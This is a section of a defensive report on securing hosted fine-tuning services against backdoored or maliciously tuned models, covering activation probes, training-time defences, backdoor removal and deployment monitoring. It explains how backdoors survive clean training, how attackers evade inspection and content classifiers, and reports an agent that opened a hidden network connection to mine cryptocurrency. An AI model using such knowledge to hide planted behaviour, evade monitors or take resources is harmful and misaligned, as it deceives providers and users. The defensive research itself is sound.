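### Probes for harmful requests

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates the probability of some property of the input. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) built one to detect attackers who train a model to exchange harmful requests and answers in cipher. The tuned model has to work out what an encoded request means, so its activations may show that the request is harmful.

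The probe reads the activations at the last token of the input, in one middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B. Youstra and colleagues trained it on several fine-tuned copies of that model, some malicious and some legitimate, and tested it on copies and encodings left out of training. The next table gives the range of accuracies across test sets.

| Monitor | Legitimate uses | Encoded harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
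| Probe | 99.6% to 100% | 96.8% to 100% |
| The tuned model judging its own input | 86.0% to 99.9% | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| A separate frontier model from 2024 | 83.0% to 99.7% | 45.8% to 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 65.9% to 99.8% | 0% to 0.2% |

Youstra and colleagues describe the probe as over 99% accurate, and it fell below that on only one of the unseen encodings. More important for a provider, one probe worked on models with different tuning data, so the provider could train one probe for each base model and apply it to every customer's job at little cost. The provider would first need examples of maliciously tuned models, because a probe trained only on plain harmful text did poorly on encoded harmful text. Adding even one family of encodings to the training data improved it sharply.

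The benchmark contains no triggered backdoors. A probe might catch a harmful request that comes with a trigger, since the request is still harmful, but there is no reason to expect it to detect a backdoor that makes the model favor one hotel. Probes meant to detect the trigger itself have performed less well. Zhong and Raghunathan built several from pairs of contrasting sentences. These probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but did not reliably separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without it.

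### From open models to a provider's own

All of these tests used open models, because outside researchers need the weights. The table compares the tests on poisoned or malicious tuning jobs.

| Method | Largest model | Poison in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | About 0.5 billion parameters | 12.5% |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | 7 billion | Trigger in half of the examples, for the models they trained |
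| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | 1% to 4.8% |
| Youstra and colleagues | 70 billion | Whole job built for the attack |

The probe seems most likely to work on a large proprietary model. It was tested on by far the largest model, and it relies on the model understanding the request, which a larger model should do at least as well. Weight inspection seems less likely to work at that scale. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned LoRA weights that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it rated a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A larger model can spread what it learns over more parameters. Nobody has published a test of trigger recovery on a model as large as current proprietary ones.

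Legitimate changes larger than the backdoor's are probably a bigger obstacle than model size. A job with 50 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones may leave the backdoor far down the list of directions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on random text, and that adding the average change to the activations makes the model write text like its fine-tuning data. For the travel company, this method would most likely reveal that the model had learned about travel, which the provider already knows.

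The provider can make the comparison more sensitive by choosing a closer reference than the base model. If the travel company tuned a model last year on data it trusts and now adds a contractor's batch, the provider could train with and without that batch and subtract one result from the other, which would largely cancel out the house style. The provider could also learn what normal weight changes look like from thousands of past jobs, whereas Khilar had about six. Both ideas follow from the published methods, but no experiment has tested them on a hosted service.

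Attackers who expect inspection may try to evade it. Zhong and Raghunathan state that their method does not withstand an adversary who knows about it, and Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe against one. Khilar did test such attackers, and two kinds defeated the method without weakening the backdoor, but both needed control over the training procedure. A hosted customer supplies only data and a few settings, which gives the provider an advantage. The theoretical work Khilar cites also suggests this advantage. It includes proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection, and a contrary argument that inspectors can reconstruct a backdoor that poisoned data alone was able to install. It is still unclear how well an attacker could evade weight inspection through the choice of data.

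Anthropic has more experience than most with such tools on large proprietary models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly, which suggests that the tools still need work. The team aims to catch misbehaviour in Anthropic's own models, which is arguably easier than finding a backdoor that a stranger has planted in one of thousands of customers' models. For now, a suspicious direction or word is better used as a lead for an auditing agent than as grounds for blocking a job.

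## Safer training runs and monitoring in use

A provider that cannot be sure of detecting a backdoor can still make one harder to install. Because it runs the training, it can add its own examples, give suspicious examples less weight, or limit how much the model changes. It also runs the finished model, so it can watch for planted behaviour in responses to real requests. The main published tests of the training methods measured a general loss of refusals or general misalignment, and a method that prevents either may not prevent behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

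### Adding safety examples

The simplest method is to add harmful requests paired with safe answers to the customer's data. In *BackdoorAlign*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a few such examples work much better when the provider ties them to a secret string of tokens. They prepared 11 examples, one for each category of a safety benchmark, and put the same 150 random tokens in front of each system message. After training, the provider puts these tokens in front of every request, and the customer never sees them. In effect, the provider plants a backdoor that makes the model answer safely when the secret tokens are present.

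Wang and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful test questions that each model did not refuse.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Harmful examples only | 75.6% | 94.9% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret | 14.9% | 3.6% |

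Both models are now obsolete, and the harmful examples contained no trigger. A request to a backdoored model could contain both the attacker's trigger and the provider's secret, and the experiment does not show which would have the stronger effect.

Ordinary safety examples may help hide a backdoor. The refusals in Souly and colleagues' Llama data taught the model when not to misbehave, but did not prevent the backdoor. A provider that adds refusals protects against customers who weaken a model's safety training, deliberately or not, but would also help a backdoored model do better on the release tests.

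### Limiting what the model learns

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares training-time defenses that a hosted service could apply to every job. The researchers trained small Qwen models on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, then asked them unrelated questions to see whether they had become generally misaligned.

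One method adds a penalty for moving away from the base model:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(tuned model, base model)

A larger λ keeps the tuned model's token probabilities closer to the base model's. Another method, preventive steering, suppresses an unwanted concept. The provider computes a persona vector e for a trait such as "evil" and adds it to the activations h during training, giving h + αe, where α sets the strength. Since the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The provider leaves the vector out when the finished model runs.

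Kaczér and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting and mixing in 5% general examples, chosen at random or by a score. The score is higher for answers to which an aligned model assigns much more probability than deliberately misaligned models do. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on bad legal advice.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to legal questions |
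|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Penalty for moving away from the base model | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Preventive steering | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Random general examples | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Selected general examples | 0.8% | 21.7% |

Kaczér and colleagues recommend the selected examples, partly because they still let customers teach the model narrow behaviour. This is a drawback for a provider worried about backdoors, because a backdoor is also narrow behaviour. The selected examples nearly eliminated the general misalignment but left the bad legal advice almost unchanged. The ordinary conversations in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o experiments had a similarly limited effect.

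The penalty and preventive steering also reduced the legal misalignment, so they might weaken a backdoor too, though none of these tests included a planted trigger. The penalty applies to every training example, including the poisoned ones, but it limits the customer's legitimate changes just as much. Steering works only for a trait the provider has thought of, and it left misaligned coding answers at 51%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

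Down-weighting multiplies the loss of each example flagged by the vetting-stage filter by a weight below 1, so good examples flagged by mistake keep some of their value. Suppose 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and a weight of 0.1 cuts an example's effect to a tenth. If the filter flags all 50, they count as five, and the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results gives an attack success rate of about 1%. If it flags only half, they count as 27.5, and the predicted rate is 74%. These figures are only illustrative because the equation describes examples at full weight, but they suggest that down-weighting cannot make up for a filter that misses much of the poison.

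### Removing a backdoor with clean training

Fine-tuning is cheap enough that a provider that has identified the poisoned examples would usually retrain from the base model without them. Methods for removing backdoors are more useful when nobody knows which examples are poisoned, or when the backdoor was already in the model before fine-tuning.

The obvious way to remove a backdoor is to continue training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this on Pythia models that switched to German after a trigger. The attack success rate fell slowly, and the pattern of decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Three models started at nearly 100% and declined at different speeds. One of them fell faster than another at first but had the higher rate after 3,000 steps. In a further test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each additional drop took much more training than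 the last. Near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly in that test, so the backdoor became harder to set off by accident as it weakened.

In a Llama model that received all its poison at the start of fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. Targeted examples worked much faster. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. A provider can do this without knowing the trigger, as long as it knows the planted behaviour.

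Raghuram and colleagues tested a defender who has neither the trigger nor the original data, only clean examples of a related task. They took a model with their film-review backdoor, trained it further on restaurant reviews and measured the attack success rate on four kinds of review:

| Test reviews | Before | After 20,000 clean reviews | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (the poisoned task) | 99% | 86% | 53% |
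| Long film reviews | 73% | 13% | 9% |
| Restaurants | 85% | 11% | 5% |
| Products | 77% | 13% | 8% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The backdoor almost disappeared from the related tasks but survived on the kind of text that had carried the poison. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to respond to the phrase together with other words that were common in short film reviews but absent from the restaurant reviews. A provider should therefore test a repair on inputs from the customer's own file. A version of the model about ten times as large showed much the same pattern.

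### Why some backdoors survive

These results seem to conflict with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which trained Claude models to misbehave after a trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The safety training included examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it.

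The online post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce this with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made them repeat a hostile sentence. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models and failed on the other four. Training on pirate-style answers removed or mostly removed it from four of the five, but the backdoor came back when the researchers then trained a model to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, it faded early and returned later in the same training.

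The way training works may explain much of this. A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions well, so training on more good answers produces little loss and changes the weights little. These examples also don't counteract the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, just as ordinary examples didn't in the original training. Pirate answers are improbable at first, so training on them changes the model's style a lot. The researchers think this change carries over to inputs with the trigger, where it hides the backdoor without removing it.

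The amount of poison probably matters too. These models had been trained on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, about half of them with the trigger, and the researchers found that more backdoor training generally made removal harder. The GPT-3.5 Turbo models that Souly and colleagues repaired had been trained on only 90 or 180 poisoned examples. They also suspect that OpenAI's service changed only a small number of weights, which could make a backdoor easier to remove. But the amount of poison cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama model that kept its backdoor through both kinds of training had been trained on the fewest examples of the five. The outcome also depended on the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and on how the researchers prepared the data.

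A poisoned customer job is closer to Souly and colleagues' experiments than to *Sleeper Agents*, so further training has a fair chance of weakening its backdoor. However, when Hu and colleagues poisoned agents in pretraining, the backdoor survived clean training in the larger ones, although a backdoor of a different design was much weaker. The poisoned agents never ran the planted command on ordinary command-line requests and did as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests. Without knowing the trigger, a provider cannot tell whether further training has removed such a backdoor, suppressed it or left it intact.

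Clean training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that appeared in at most 0.2% of answers but helped the model to score well. Reinforcement learning on clean data rewarded the behaviour, and in Claude Haiku 4.5 its rate rose to about 98% on prompts like the training data and about 13% on unfamiliar ones. A service that offers reinforcement fine-tuning should therefore audit the model after the last round of training, even if it passed an earlier audit. This behaviour needed an outside network connection during training, which a provider can block.

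### Removal without the trigger, and with it

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied a way to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that the unknown one goes too. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In other cases, the original trigger partly or fully kept its effect, or began to set off the new behaviour.

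Removing the second backdoor also removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to carry on with the user's task despite the known trigger, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training the model to say it had noticed the trigger and decline worked in 14 of 18. The models' internal activations still showed traces of the original trigger, and the experiments do not establish whether later training could revive the behaviour. They also used only one small open model. A provider would need strong evidence before making this method routine, because it involves deliberately putting a backdoor into a customer's product.

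If an audit has already found the trigger, a more precise repair is possible. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare the model's average activations with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction b, scaled to length 1. A simple edit stops a weight matrix W from writing anything along that direction:

W′ = W − b(b<sup>T</sup>W)

This simple version can make the model less safe because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore protect four refusal directions while removing the rest. Of the defences they compared, their method had the lowest average attack success rate and changed ordinary answers the least. The success rate was 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. The method needs neither the poisoned data nor a clean copy of the model. A provider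 could use it to keep a customer's application running while investigating the data, but should test the edited model on variants of the trigger before relying on it.

### Watching the model in use

A classifier that screens a deployed model's answers can catch harmful content without knowing the trigger, and it is more likely to detect a backdoor that is used repeatedly. If it catches 90% of harmful answers and its misses are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of three harmful answers.

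False alarms can obscure the real ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a tuned model that gives 10,000 answers a month would produce about 10 false alarms, and three real ones would be hard to notice in the monthly total. A person or an AI reviewer therefore has to read the flagged answers and compare them with the base model's answers to the same requests.

Content classifiers fail when the planted behaviour does not look harmful. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier, on 409 transcripts from their training run. It flagged 13, none of which contained the planted behaviour. An AI auditor with repeatedly refined instructions did little better, as only one of its 22 flags was correct. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have noticed the behaviour. They also describe an agent at Alibaba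 that opened a hidden network connection and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Training-time monitoring missed this, but firewall alerts revealed it. When a model can use tools, the provider should log its commands and network connections as well as its text.

Biased advice leaves no such trace, because any one answer would look like an ordinary recommendation. In another of Lai and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model went from mentioning one brand in 7% of its answers about 3D printers to mentioning it in 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the planted text as advertising and refused to repeat it, so this part of the attack failed on the stronger model.

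Counting recommendations across many answers is a weak way for a provider to detect a backdoor, because a rare trigger barely changes the overall rate. Suppose the dishonest travel assistant normally recommends a partner hotel in 20% of its answers and always does so when a trigger appears, in one request out of 100. The overall rate rises only to 20.8%. Even with an exact baseline, the provider would need about 10,000 answers for that difference to reach two standard errors, and a seasonal offer could easily cause a larger one. Complaints from users may be a better source of leads. Users need a way to send them directly to the provider, because a dishonest account holder would not pass them on.

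### From a flagged answer to the training job

To find the trigger in a flagged request, the provider can replay the request on the tuned model and the base model, then delete parts of it until the behaviour disappears. This works only if somebody has kept the request. On Bedrock, the customer would have to keep it, and a dishonest customer could alter or withhold the logs.

A useful log entry would record the tuned model's identifier, the time, the system message, the request, the answer and any actions the model took. The provider should be able to use the identifier to find the training job and its data file, settings and starting model. It can then search the file for the suspected trigger and use a tracing method to find the training examples that led to the answer.

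If the replay confirms serious harm, the provider should suspend the tuned model at once and preserve its weights and data as evidence. Suspending the whole account is harder to justify while the customer may be a victim. The travel company could switch to an earlier tuned model or to the base model with written instructions while it checks its contractor's work. The provider should also look for the same poisoned examples in other customers' files and for other models trained from the suspended one, because copies of the backdoor could still be running elsewhere.

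### What honest customers pay

Training-time defences apply to every job, so their drawbacks fall almost entirely on honest customers. Kaczér and colleagues measured how well small Qwen models learned three legitimate tasks: arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings, questions in Faroese, and mathematics taught by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | Swapped symbols | Faroese | Mathematics |
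|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 42% | 91% |
| Penalty for moving away from the base model | 0% | 45% | 88% |
| Preventive steering | 35% | 49% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompting | 35% | 43% | 91% |
| Random general examples | 29% | 41% | 91% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large failures are clear. The penalty stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols at all, and steering left the mathematics model worse than before training. A customer who wants a house style might not notice a problem, but one with an unusual task, who has the most reason to fine-tune, could pay for a model that has not learned it. A provider that uses such a method should tell customers, so that they do not blame their data for poor results.

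Repairs also reduce a model's general abilities. The post on *Sleeper Agents* reports a fairly substantial loss of ability after pirate training, though the researchers expect further training could recover most of it. Huang and colleagues' more successful version lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

Adding 5% more examples makes training about 5% longer, which few customers would mind. Checking answers is more noticeable. If the provider holds each answer until a classifier has checked it, every user waits, and the application cannot display text as the model generates it. Running the check afterwards avoids this delay but lets the first harmful answers through. The wait is easier to justify for an assistant that can move money or delete files than for one that suggests hotels.

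The main drawback of logging is the loss of privacy. Clients may tell a travel assistant about an illness or a family dispute, and a full log would leave these details with a provider they have never dealt with. Deleting unflagged requests after a few weeks limits the exposure, but also destroys evidence that may be needed if a complaint arrives months later. Keeping only flagged requests protects more people, but loses the hotel recommendations that no classifier would flag. The provider could instead let customers hold the full logs, encrypted, and keep a fingerprint that would reveal later changes. A dishonest customer could still refuse to hand the logs over, so the provider has a stronger case for keeping its own copy when an application is open to the public.
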